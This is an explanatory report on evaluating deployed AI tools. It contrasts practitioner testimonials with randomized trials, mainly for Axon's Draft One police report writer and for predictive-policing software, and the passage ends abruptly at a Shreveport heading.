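# Practitioner Testimonials and Controlled Trials as Evidence That Deployed AI Works

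## What users' reports and controlled trials each measure

In April 2024, a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, credited a new AI report writer with an "82% decrease in time spent writing reports" (Police Magazine, *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool*, 2024). Later that year, Adams, Barter and colleagues reported in *No Man's Hand* (2024) that they detected no time savings in a randomized trial of the same product in Manchester, New Hampshire.

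The product is Draft One, from Axon, the world's largest maker of body-worn cameras. An officer's camera records a call, software transcribes the audio, and a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) drafts the narrative, which the officer must edit and sign. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, write that hundreds of police departments across the United States use it. Related programs draft doctors' notes and write software. Police departments also buy systems that forecast where crime will happen, listen for gunfire or review camera footage.

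Evidence that an AI tool works usually reaches a police chief or a hospital manager as a testimonial or a controlled trial. A testimonial is a practitioner's own statement, in an interview, survey or advertisement, of what a tool did for their work. A controlled trial compares people who have the tool with similar people who do not. Testimonials tend to arrive first because they cost almost nothing to collect. When Adams and colleagues ran their trial, nobody had published an experimental test of the savings Axon was advertising.

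### What a user can and cannot observe

An officer who uses a drafting tool every night knows things that outsiders don't, such as how much effort it takes, whether it is convenient in a patrol car, and when it has worked impressively or failed badly. These observations are often unflattering. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) relays a Forbes account of emails from officers in Lafayette, who had spent seven months testing another Axon product, Form One. The tool got names and license plates wrong even when they were stated clearly in the footage, and one officer complained that a simple form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes.

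That complaint deserves a good deal of trust because the form is short and nearly the same each time, so the officer knows fairly well how long it takes by hand. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the UK government's evaluation manual, has a similar case. If a project brings water to a village and households then spend less time fetching it, an evaluator can credit the project without a comparison group, provided they are confident that nothing else would have changed.

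A second Fort Collins officer told CNN's Duffy and Williams that a narrative report that might once have taken 45 minutes now takes 10. The officer can check the 10 minutes against a clock, but the 45 is a guess about a report that nobody wrote. Report times also vary widely. In Manchester's records from before the trial, they averaged about 55 minutes, with a standard deviation of 47. No user ever observes the **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened to the same people or places without the tool.

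Fort Collins compared reports written with and without Draft One. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, gave the department's averages as eight minutes with the tool and 23 without it. This is better evidence than memory, but the two sets of reports may differ. Axon's default settings restrict the tool to minor incidents and exclude arrests and felonies. If Fort Collins kept those settings, some of the Draft One reports took less time because the calls were simpler.

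A single user also cannot observe rates across all cases. Fradella and White describe an Australian test of Draft One on a past case, in which the draft stated that a person had earlier threatened a woman's life, although the woman had said on the footage that there were no threats. The officer who caught this learned that the tool can reverse a witness's account, but not how often it does so over thousands of drafts. Errors that a reviewing officer misses do not affect that officer's opinion of the tool.

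The work also affects other people. Police reports guide charges and plea negotiations, usually after the officer has moved on to other calls. Because nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, the report is often the main account a case depends on.

### One department, several designs

Tarnwick, a hypothetical police department with 80 patrol officers spread evenly over four districts, has bought a drafting tool, and the chief wants to know whether officers now finish accurate reports sooner. Officer Dunn gives an enthusiastic testimonial, telling the chief that a burglary report that would have taken her an hour took 25 minutes. The counterfactual is the time Dunn would have spent on that report, that night, without the tool. Nobody can measure it for one report, but the chief can estimate it for a group.

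The most direct way to measure how much time the tool saves is a **randomized controlled trial**, in which the tool is assigned at random so that the groups differ only by luck and by whether they have the tool. The chief draws 40 names from a hat, and those officers use the tool for three months while the other 40 write as before. Reports average 46 minutes with the tool and 50 without it, so the estimated saving is four minutes per report.

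Now suppose 12 of the 40 officers with the tool never open it. An **intention-to-treat** analysis compares everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it, so the 12 stay in. Dropping them would lose the comparability that the draw created, because the 28 who persisted may be the ones on quiet shifts, while the other group would still include everyone. The result understates what the tool does for an officer who uses it every time, but it describes what happens when a department hands the tool out, which is what the chief is deciding whether to do.

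A chief who has already paid for 80 licences can still run a trial through a **randomized rollout**, in which chance determines who receives the tool first and who waits. If Tarnwick can train only 40 officers before the summer, the chief can draw lots for the spring places and compare the two halves until the other 40 are trained. The UK government's Evaluation Task Force notes in its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* that this is often easier with AI than with a new building, because the agency controls who can use a digital system and when. Where everybody already has access, the Task Force suggests randomizing encouragement or training instead.

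Officers talk to each other, though. If Dunn learns that the drafts improve when she describes aloud what she sees, her partner will soon do the same, even without the tool. **Cluster randomization** means assigning whole groups, such as districts or shifts, instead of individuals. In Tarnwick, the chief might toss a coin to decide which two districts get the tool. This keeps officers who have the tool apart from those who don't, but it makes the result less precise because the chief now has four units to compare instead of 80. The two quietest districts could easily get the tool by chance.

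A **stepped-wedge trial** gets more information from so few groups. Every group eventually gets the tool, in random order. Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard (2019), in *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*, stress that all groups begin without it and switch in one direction only. In Tarnwick, nobody has the tool in the first quarter. North is drawn first and starts in the second quarter, another district follows each quarter, and by the fifth all four have it. The chief can compare North with the districts still waiting and with its own earlier record, which helps to separate the tool's effect from a summer rise in burglaries. The trial takes more than a year, and the supplier may well change the software in that time.

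Suppose the chief had not drawn lots, but had given the tool to East because its commander asked for it. East's average falls from 56 minutes to 48. West, without the tool, falls from 50 to 45 because the department shortened its forms that month. A **difference-in-differences** comparison subtracts the change in the group without the tool from the change in the group with it, so the estimated saving from the tool is eight minutes less five, or three. Officers in East, asked for a testimonial, would probably credit the tool with all eight. The calculation assumes that without the tool East's times would have changed as much as West's did. The Evaluation Task Force calls this the common-trends assumption and concedes that nobody can test it directly, though similar movements in earlier years make it easier to believe. The assumption is doubtful here because a commander keen enough to ask for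 the tool may also have been trying to speed up paperwork in other ways. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), guidance for British forces, accordingly treats the method as a fallback for when time, cost or simultaneous changes rule out a randomized trial.

So far the chief has learned about speed but not accuracy. An **outcome audit** checks all of a system's past outputs against independent records of what happened. Tarnwick checks all 600 drafts from the spring against the camera footage and finds that 48 of them, or 8%, contain something the footage contradicts. Counting complaints would have taken less work but produced a smaller number. The Evaluation Task Force illustrates this with an imagined AI system that screens grant applications. Some people whom it wrongly rejects never appeal, so appeals understate the errors. The audit lacks a counterfactual, so the chief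 cannot tell whether 8% is worse than officers manage on their own until somebody checks a batch of unaided reports in the same way.

Controlled trials give an average for the people and period studied, but on their own they do not explain it. If Tarnwick's tool saves nothing, the software may be poor, or officers may be retyping every draft out of habit. The College of Policing recommends interviews and observation to tell these explanations apart, and for that purpose Dunn's account of how she works is better evidence than any average.

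### Reading a confidence interval

In Tarnwick's randomized controlled trial, the estimated saving was four minutes. If the chief had drawn different names, more of the slow writers might have landed in one group and changed the estimate. A **confidence interval** is the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. For an estimate like this one, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically shift from one draw to the next.

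Suppose officers' personal averages have a standard deviation of 15 minutes. With 40 officers in each group, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/40), or about 3.4 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 minutes saved to 3 minutes lost. If the department repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect.

Because the interval includes zero, a statistician would call the result "not significant", but the data are compatible with a saving of ten minutes as well as with none. The chief's decision should depend on how much time the tool must save to cover the cost of its licences. If they pay for themselves only at 15 minutes a report, the trial is enough to decide against the tool, but if they pay for themselves at three, the question is still open.

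**Statistical power** is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Tarnwick's trial had a power of about 85% for a ten-minute saving but only about 22% for a four-minute one. Raising the second figure to 80% would take some 220 officers in each group, and Tarnwick employs 80 in all. HM Treasury warns that small studies of small effects tend to produce false negatives, in which a policy appears to have done nothing when it did have an effect. For Manchester, the estimate and standard error from Adams and colleagues imply an interval from about 20% less time to about 20% more, calculated on the logarithmic scale to reduce the influence of the few very long reports. This interval excludes a cut of 82% but not one of 10%.

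### Four things "it works" can mean

The College of Policing advises police forces to decide which benefits they want before designing an evaluation, such as saving time, reducing human error, improving victims' experiences and making staff more confident. Broadened slightly, these are the four things people mean when they say an AI tool works.

*Time saved* is the easiest to measure, but someone has to choose whose time to count. A draft that saves Dunn ten minutes may add five to her sergeant's work. Axon's pitch is that officers will spend the freed hours on patrol, training or rest. Nothing guarantees this, so the College of Policing asks forces to track how the hours are used.

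*Quality of the output* needs its own evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial where AI summaries shorten clinical paperwork. Such a trial shows a gain in efficiency, but not whether the summaries kept the clinical meaning or whether later care was safe. One way to assess quality is **blinded review**, in which people rate work without knowing whether the writer used AI. Tarnwick could strip the names and software markings from 100 reports and send them to sergeants in the next county. Axon ran a double-blind study with 24 experts, and Draft One's narratives did as well as or better than officers' own on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, a list that does not include accuracy. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, describes a different assessment, in which experienced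 police managers marked AI reports down on accuracy and usefulness.

*Well-being of the user* is where testimonials are strongest, since nobody knows better than Dunn whether she goes home less tired. A tool that doesn't change writing times could still be worth having if it makes the last hour of a shift less miserable. Even so, the chief would want to ask the officers without the tool as well, in case everyone's mood has improved because the department hired more people.

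*The result for the public* covers crimes solved, calls answered and people wrongly accused. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* warns that an inaccurate report could lead to charges against an innocent person while the actual criminal goes unnoticed. Such harm is rare, surfaces months later in court and falls on someone who never used the software. It might happen once in several years in a department of Tarnwick's size, so a three-month trial has almost no power to detect a change in how often it happens. The chief would have to check reports against the footage for the errors that lead to such charges.

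## AI-drafted police reports in Manchester, New Hampshire

Draft One uses the camera's audio but not its video. After a call, the officer enters the type of crime, its seriousness and whether there was an arrest. The program combines this with a transcript of the audio and Axon's instructions on how to write a police report, and sends everything to a large language model, which in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4. Within seconds, the model returns a draft that gives the date, time and officer, then the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted and the grounds for suspicion.

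Murphy and O'Brien (2024) report in *Cops are using AI to write reports* that Axon also tested software that described the video, but dropped it because some of the descriptions were insensitive. A bruise or a shake of the head therefore appears in the draft only if someone mentions it aloud. Otherwise, the officer has to type it in.

Axon's checks include blanks for the officer to fill in, optional deliberate errors to find, and a setting that lets departments decide how much of the text officers must write themselves. The officer then confirms having reviewed the draft and copies the text out of Axon's software. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported that officers in Aurora, Colorado, paste it into a Word document, revise it there and move the result to the department's records system. The digital-rights group EFF found that the draft disappears when the officer closes the window. Unless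 a department saves the drafts itself, nobody can later conduct an outcome audit by comparing them with the signed reports and the footage.

### The advertised savings

In Axon's launch announcement for Draft One, a Fort Collins sergeant put the time saving at 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* traces that figure to officers' own estimates. The department's averages, obtained by KQED, were eight minutes with the tool and 23 without. They imply a cut of 65%, so the department's own records already showed a smaller saving than the sergeant reported.

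Even 65% may be too high. Axon's default settings limit the tool to minor incidents, but Sergeant Robert Younger told Murphy and O'Brien that Fort Collins officers could use it on any type of report. He also said it worked badly in the downtown bar district because of the noise. Officers who learned this would have kept writing up bar fights without it. If bar fights take longer to write up than thefts, this raised the average time for unaided reports, whether or not the software saved any time.

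Sergeant Matt Gilmore of Oklahoma City had spent nearly an hour searching for a group of suspects with his dog, and would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing the report. The AI tool drafted it in eight seconds. He called the draft better than anything he could have written and "100% accurate". It included the color of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned and Gilmore did not remember hearing. Catching such details is an advantage of working from a recording, but Gilmore could not vouch for this one from memory. Checking it would have meant replaying the audio, and the eight seconds do not include any checking. Oklahoma City also allowed the tool only for minor incidents without an arrest, so a mistake in one of its drafts was less likely to come to light in court.

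When Proof News asked Axon about the gap between its claims and independent research, a spokesperson said that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, and that the company's figures reflected the experience of many agencies. That is 22 minutes a report. For 22 minutes to be 82% of the writing time, the average report would have to take 27 minutes. In Manchester it took 55, so the same saving there would be 40%. Including more agencies reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't show how long the reports would have taken without Draft One. If officers everywhere overestimate that time, the total will overstate the saving, however many reports it covers.

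Axon's chief executive has said that Draft One could free up 25% of an officer's time, and Police Magazine reports the company's finding that officers spend up to 15 hours a week on what is essentially data entry. Few buyers can check such numbers. About three quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### How the trial worked

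The police department in Manchester, a city of about 115,000 people, wanted to test Draft One before adopting it. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, ran the evaluation with Matthew Barter, a lieutenant in the department, and three other researchers. They had no outside funding and declared no conflicts of interest. Adams had been lecturing police executives on these tools and expected this one to save time.

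The team pre-registered the trial, putting their hypothesis and method of analysis on record before collecting any data. This matters when a result depends on which reports the analyst includes, as Manchester's did.

Adams and colleagues recruited 85 of the department's 106 patrol officers. The rest were in training, on leave or unwilling to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 42 volunteers to use Draft One and 43 to a control group that wrote reports as before. The groups were similar. The median officer was 33 years old with a little over four years' service in the Draft One group, and 30 with three and a half years' service in the control group. More of the Draft One group worked days (40% against 26%), but random assignment often produces a gap of that size among 85 people.

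Officers in the first group watched a 17-minute training video at roll call in May 2024. It told them to describe aloud what they saw, to check every draft, and to open the report in the department's records system before generating the narrative. The last instruction was needed because the trial's only outcome was the number of minutes between creating a report and submitting it, as logged by that system. If an officer had generated the draft before opening the report, some of the work would have gone untimed, making the tool look faster than it was.

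The timestamps do not depend on anybody's memory, but they measure elapsed time, not effort. If an officer opens a report, answers another call and finishes the next day, the system records a very long time for that report. This happens in both groups, so it does not favor either, but it makes the recorded times vary widely. Disruptions during the trial also affected both groups and added to the variation. Every shift got a new lieutenant as the trial began, and a shooting involving an officer took up much of the department's attention in the last week.

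The trial produced 755 reports, about nine per officer. Some officers are slow every time, so nine reports from one person carry less information than nine from different people. Adams and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which treats each duration as a sum of four parts:

minutes = *baseline* + *effect of the tool* + *officer's usual deviation* + *everything else about that report*

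The baseline is the control group's average. The tool's effect, which the trial was designed to estimate, applies only to officers in the Draft One group. The officer's deviation is how much faster or slower that officer tends to be than the rest of the group. The comparison is by intention to treat.

Before the trial, the team calculated that they needed 351 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-minute saving, given that past durations had a standard deviation of 47 minutes. The trial had 755 reports in all, so they considered it well powered.

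### What the intervals rule out

In the pre-registered analysis, the tool saved an estimated 29.7 minutes per report, with a standard error of 39.6 minutes. This implies a 95% confidence interval from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost, so the result is compatible with both a large benefit and a serious failure.

The interval is so wide because the standard deviation of report durations was 519 minutes, eleven times the 47 the team had expected. With that much variation, detecting a ten-minute saving would take about 42,000 reports in each group, but the 85 officers wrote a total of 6,084 in a year. Without the 23 reports that took four hours or more, the standard deviation falls to 36 minutes.

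Adams and colleagues also ran four more analyses that they had not pre-registered. The estimates are below, with intervals calculated from the standard errors. Negative numbers mean time saved.

| Analysis | Reports | Change with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, in minutes (pre-registered) | 755 | −29.7 min | −107 to +48 min |
| All reports, logarithmic scale | 755 | −2% | −20% to +20% |
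| Without the longest 5% | 717 | +2.9 min | −4 to +10 min |
| Under four hours only | 732 | +2.1 min | −6 to +10 min |
| Under one hour only | 496 | +0.4 min | −3 to +4 min |

The last three analyses look the most precise, and the one without the longest 5% of reports seems to exclude a saving of ten minutes. However, dropping reports because they took a long time means selecting on the outcome the tool was supposed to change. Suppose three reports would take 40, 50 and 70 minutes by hand, and a tool cuts each by a fifth, to 32, 40 and 56. The true saving averages about 11 minutes. If only reports under an hour are kept, the 70-minute report drops out of the control group, but its 56-minute counterpart stays in the group with the tool. The averages become 45 and 43 minutes, so the measured saving is only about 2 minutes. In Manchester, the one-hour limit removed 259 reports, a third of the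 total, so that row deserves little weight. Trimming the longest 5% removed only 38, so the distortion is probably small, but the case against a ten-minute saving depends on that trimming.

The logarithmic analysis avoids this problem because it keeps every report. The estimated coefficient was −0.023, with a standard error of 0.104, which corresponds to about 2% less time per report with the tool (e^−0.023 ≈ 0.977). The 95% confidence interval, −0.227 to 0.181, ranges from about 20% less time to 20% more.

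On this scale, an 82% cut is a coefficient of −1.71, more than sixteen standard errors from the estimate. The 65% cut implied by the Fort Collins averages is about ten standard errors away, a saving of 22 minutes on Manchester's 55 is nearly five, and a 10% cut is less than one. Adams and colleagues conclude that departments can expect no time savings, which is a stronger claim than this interval supports. They showed that the advertised savings did not happen in Manchester and that any real saving was modest. A difference-in-differences analysis of the full year's 6,084 reports found no significant effect either.

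A drawback of the logarithmic scale is that it describes the typical report, whereas a department pays for total hours, and long reports account for a large share of those. If Draft One helped only with the few longest cases, this analysis would give that help little weight. The main analysis would count that help in full but is too noisy to detect it.

### Whether a modest saving would pay

Manchester decided not to buy Draft One. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, a podcast from the American research institute RTI International, Adams explains that Axon quoted over $500,000 for its full software package. That was 23% of the department's budget after staff pay, and Draft One alone would have taken about 11%.

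A rough calculation suggests that even a 20% time saving, the hopeful end of the interval, would not have covered Draft One's cost. KQED gives the price in East Palo Alto, California, as about $70 per camera per month, or $840 a year. Officers in the Manchester trial each filed about 72 reports a year, so at that price Draft One would cost nearly $12 a report. If an officer's time costs the city a dollar a minute, Draft One would have to save nearly 12 minutes per report to break even, but a 20% cut to a 55-minute report saves 11. A department with higher wages or busier officers would get a different answer.

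Based on the same figures, the tool seems unlikely to free up a quarter of an officer's week. At 55 minutes each, 72 reports take 66 hours a year, a little over an hour a week. Even if the software wrote every report instantly, it would save only about 3% of a 40-hour week. The count may miss supplementary reports and other paperwork, but these would have to take many times as long as the counted reports for the total to approach ten hours a week.

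### What the officers thought afterwards

After the trial, the researchers surveyed the officers and their supervisors. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that 48% of the officers who had used Draft One believed it saved them time. The control officers had kept writing reports by hand, yet their views of the tool's usefulness, speed and effect on quality did not differ significantly from the users' views. Officers could evidently form favorable opinions of Draft One without using it. But with at most 85 respondents, the survey could detect only large differences, around 30 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so using the tool may still have changed some minds.

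Adams told RTI International that the officers who reported savings were simply wrong. Barter told Proof News that drafting with the tool takes less thought and so feels quicker. Both may be right about most of the officers, but the trial estimated an average, which would also be near zero if the tool saved some officers ten minutes a report and slowed others by ten. The trial does justify Adams's narrower warning to police chiefs that half their staff can sincerely say a tool saves time while the department's total hours stay the same.

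The supervisors were more impressed than the patrol officers. They noticed improvements in the quality and completeness of reports as well as in efficiency. But they did not rate the reports blind, and some may have known which officers had the new tool.

### A blinded test of quality

In 2026, Adams et al. separately tested report quality, using reports from a randomized trial of Draft One, probably the Manchester one. They recruited 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, who had spent an average of nearly 22 years approving reports. The officers rated 80 reports without knowing which 20 had started as Draft One drafts, giving 354 ratings in total, or four or five per report. When asked to guess which reports had involved AI, they did no better than chance.

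The raters found no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = .038). If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. According to the ACLU, the gap is like a report falling from the 50th percentile to the 36th, or about a third of a standard deviation.

The result is worrying, though weaker than it looks. The reviewers rated six aspects of each report, and with six independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 is about 26%. Adams et al. also note that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six aspects, which would happen only about 3% of the time if each were a fair coin toss for or against the tool. But the six ratings are not independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. The sample included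 only 20 AI-assisted reports, so a few bad ones could have produced much of the gap. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not whether it agreed with the camera footage, so a fluent draft that reverses a witness's account could score well.

Even so, nothing in the study supports the claim that Draft One improves reports. Text analysis found that the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read, though the reviewers' ratings did not reflect this. The reviewers rated these reports lower for completeness, as one would expect from a tool that does not use video, but approved them as often as the others.

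One of the best remaining arguments for Draft One after 2024 was the suggestion by Adams and colleagues that it might save sergeants time if they sent back fewer reports for correction. In the blinded study, reviewers approved about 22% of reports whether or not AI had helped write them. If the ratings were spread evenly over the reports, the margin of error on that comparison is at least ten percentage points either way, so Draft One could still save sergeants a moderate amount of time. The favorable impressions of Manchester's own supervisors are weak evidence that it does, since reviewers who did not know which reports had used AI did not see the improvement.

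### A slower tool in Hertfordshire

In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary tried a different product on a harder task. When a victim of domestic abuse calls about a non-urgent case, an officer interviews them by video. A tool called ADA (Anathem Digital Assistant) transcribes the interview and drafts a witness statement, which the officer corrects and the witness signs. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) combined user interviews, a comparison of texts, and the force's own performance data.

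Most of the users interviewed thought that ADA had made preparing statements quicker, but in the performance data, incidents took an average of 18.5 minutes longer with the tool, which would add roughly an hour to a shift. When the police opened an investigation, the kind of case ADA was mainly designed for, the call took six minutes longer and the paperwork 48 minutes longer, a total of close to an hour. When there was no crime to investigate, the call took two minutes longer and the paperwork 12 minutes longer. About 11% of calls required a statement, and weighting the two kinds of call accordingly gives almost exactly the 18.5-minute average.

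These figures come from a comparison without random assignment. The force supplied only averages, so the evaluators could not run statistical tests. Most officers worked on the video team for a few months, often because they were on restricted duties, and left just as they had learned to use the tool. Harder cases may also have gone to ADA more often. They probably don't explain all of the extra 48 minutes of paperwork, but it is unclear how much the tool caused.

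The interviews explain the disagreement better than the averages do. An officer with dyslexia described huge time savings and said it was easier to pay attention to the witness without having to type. Experienced officers who wrote well reported that correcting a disjointed draft took longer than writing their own. Some of the time savings were therefore probably real, and they went to the officers who found writing hardest. An average like Manchester's could hide this difference between officers.

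Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also described the errors that made checking necessary. The developers' error log listed invented details, such as a physical description of someone the witness had never described and clear weather that nobody had mentioned. In one case, the officer wrote that the suspect knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, while ADA wrote that he took it and disconnected the call. A tired officer could easily miss the difference, and a defense lawyer could use it. The AI-drafted statements had fewer than half as many grammatical errors as the officers' own but were significantly harder to read, much like the AI-assisted reports in the American blinded study.

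The evaluators concluded that version 1 had not proved itself and recommended going on to version 2, which was ready for its first trials.

### Anchorage, and the errors of 2026

Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One free for 90 days in 2024 and decided not to continue. According to Early's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*, deputy chief Gina Burington told the city's assembly that the department had hoped for significant time savings but had not found them. Reviewing the drafts used up the time officers saved on writing, and they had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud. This is much weaker evidence of the size of the effect than a randomized trial, but it carries some weight because the department had nothing to gain from a disappointing result and its reasons match those Manchester's officers gave.

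Several kinds of errors made the news in 2026. In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the draft stated that the officer had turned into a frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) covered the story in January, and the OECD incident database entry *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) identifies the tool as Draft One. Any reviewer would catch the frog error, but the Australian draft that reversed a woman's account of threats is far more dangerous because it reads like an ordinary police report.

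Sergeant Keel of Heber City, who explained the frog error to reporters, also said that the software saved him six to eight hours a week. Both can be true, since an absurd error takes seconds to delete. But his estimate is several times the hour or so a week that Manchester's patrol officers spent on all their incident reports. He may write far more than they do, or he may overestimate how long his paperwork used to take. Without records of how long it took before he had the software, neither he nor his department can find out which.

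### Does a trial from 2024 still count?

Defenders of the tool can fairly object that the trial covered only volunteers with a median of three and a half years' service, in one mid-sized city's department, over a few weeks. The researchers acknowledge this and ask for replications in larger, smaller and rural agencies. Adams has since told RTI International that more and more departments have found the same in their own use of Draft One, but he did not present these findings as results of controlled trials.

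A more serious objection is that Manchester's officers used the product in its first months, when it ran on GPT-4, and language models have improved greatly since. A newer model should make fewer mistakes in summarizing a transcript, which would leave officers with less to correct, but it would not help with what the microphone missed. In December 2026, Fradella and White were still citing the 2024 trial on speed, and they described the early evidence on the tool's effectiveness as unpromising. Adams, whom the ACLU quotes, goes further and says that no independent evaluation supports the vendors' claims. The current version's effect on writing time is therefore unknown, and the advertised 82% is no better supported than it was in 2024.

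The explanation that Adams and colleagues give for their result suggests that a later product might do better if it also reduced data entry. Data entry makes up much of a police report, and even a perfect narrative generator would leave all of it to the officer. Officers make a separate entry for every victim, witness and suspect they spoke to and for every item of property they recovered. Many also already use templates for the narratives of common calls.

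Axon's answer to that problem is Form One, which fills in the fields. Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, complained about Form One, although their chief had called Draft One "incredibly popular" in 2024. According to Techdirt, Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product, and neither the company nor the department provided any figures on how it has performed since.

Axon may soon have the data to calculate the first error rate for Form One across many departments. In a 2026 document on the product's data handling, Axon describes using a language model to sort officers' reasons for rejecting the tool's suggestions into categories of error, without any person seeing the contents of the form. Dividing the number of these rejections by the number of suggestions would give an error rate, but it would be too low because it would leave out every wrong name that an officer accepted.

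## Crime-prediction maps in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia

Nobody can see a burglary that a patrol prevented, yet the early case for crime-prediction software consisted mostly of press praise and before-and-after figures. *Time* magazine's list of the best inventions of 2011 included a system that police in Santa Cruz, California, were testing. In July 2013, Atlanta began using software from the same company, PredPol, in two of its six police zones. Over the next three months, crime in those zones was 8% and 9% lower than a year earlier, while in the other four it rose or stayed flat. Atlanta's police chief published these figures in an article he wrote with two of PredPol's founders.

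The four other zones make this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the department chose the two zones itself, and three months is a short period. If it chose zones that had just had a bad year, crime there would probably have fallen anyway, a pattern called regression to the mean.

### How the software ranks places

The software divides a city into cells about the size of a block, estimates how much crime to expect in each, and marks the highest-ranked cells on a map for officers to visit between calls. PredPol used cells 150 meters square and an epidemic-type aftershock model, which seismologists developed for earthquakes. Each crime briefly raises the risk of another nearby, much as an earthquake makes further tremors more likely. Burglars, for example, often return to streets they know.

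The expected number of crimes per day in a cell is

*rate* = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the cell, of θω × e^(−ω × days since that crime)

Here μ is the cell's long-term background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off directly, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades. Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, or one every hundred days, and both θ and ω are 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which doubles the rate. After a week the addition has halved, and after a month it is almost gone.

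Crime records do not show which burglaries were aftershocks, so the software starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω and calculates the probability that each crime was an aftershock of each earlier one. If half of a cell's current rate comes from last night's burglary, a new burglary there has a 50% chance of being an aftershock of that one. The software then uses these probabilities to update its estimates of μ, θ and ω, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

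Other systems rank cells differently. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used a regression on recent crime, disorder calls and similar indicators to estimate the chance of a property crime in each cell in the coming month. HunchLab, which Philadelphia tested, uses hundreds of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs include past crimes, the density of bus stops, household incomes and the time of day.

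### Los Angeles and Kent: the software against human analysts

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported two experiments that compared the aftershock model with the analysts who normally tell officers where to patrol. The paper disclosed that two of its seven authors had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on the company's board of advisers. The experiments' design left little room for the researchers' hopes to bias the accuracy results, but the estimated effect on crime depends more on how they analyzed the data.

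The experiment in Kent, England, tested only how accurate the predictions were. On 58 days in early 2013, the software and a police analyst each marked 20 cells per shift in each of two areas. No officer received either map, so patrols sent in response could not prevent crimes and make correct predictions look wrong. The analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task, mostly studying known offenders. In Maidstone, 9.8% of crimes fell in the software's cells and 6.8% in the analyst's, although each set covered only about 0.1% of the land. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%.

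In Los Angeles, officers patrolled the cells marked on the maps. On each of 510 test days across three police divisions, an analyst and the software each prepared a map, and a random number generator chose which one the division's officers received for the next 24 hours. The maps looked identical and officers did not know there were two kinds, so enthusiasm for new technology could not have affected how they patrolled. The software's cells contained 4.2% of the crimes on the days officers used them, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' cells.

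The software was therefore about twice as accurate as the Los Angeles analysts, though about 96% of crimes still happened outside its cells. This was partly because the analysts focused on recent crimes. In the Southwest division, only 27% of their cells reappeared the next day, compared with 97% of the software's, and 62% of the software's cells were still on the map a month later. The software mostly marked places with a lot of crime all year, and aftershocks changed the map only slightly. A simple map of the past year's crimes might have done nearly as well. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data in which models like theirs beat standard hot-spot maps, but their experiments compared the software only with the analysts and with maps of the last three or seven days of crime.

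Their best-known result is that patrols guided by the software cut crime by 7.4%. This figure compares software-guided patrols with no such patrols, rather than software days with analyst days. It comes from a regression of each day's crime on the number of minutes officers spent in the marked cells. On software days, each extra minute was associated with 0.00098 fewer crimes in the division, or about one fewer crime per 17 hours of patrol. At the average amount of patrol, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is about 1% to 14%.

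Which map officers received was random, but how long they spent in the cells was not. The department told them to go when they had time. On a quiet day, officers answer fewer calls and have more time to patrol, so patrol minutes would correlate with low crime even if the patrols had no effect.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In Southwest, when officers were not using the software's map, its cells contained 4.7% of crimes. If that share is typical, the cells in an average division would contain fewer than three of the 58 crimes a week, so preventing all of them would not account for a reduction of 4.3 crimes a week. Some of the reduction would have to come from outside the cells. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees a patrol may lie low for hours, and other studies have found that patrols reduce crime in neighboring streets. But the quiet-day explanation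 fits the numbers equally well.

Comparing the two kinds of day avoids this problem, because quiet days were equally likely to fall in either group. Mohler and colleagues' counts give about 7.8 crimes per division on software days and 7.9 on analyst days. After adjusting for the mix of divisions, the difference is about 1%. If crimes occur independently of one another, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% fewer crimes with the software to 5% more. The regression also shows no clear difference. Its estimate for analyst days was about half its estimate for software days and not statistically significant, but the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the gap's standard error. The trial showed that the software predicted crime better than the analysts did, but not whether using it prevented more crime.

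### Shreveport: uneven patrols

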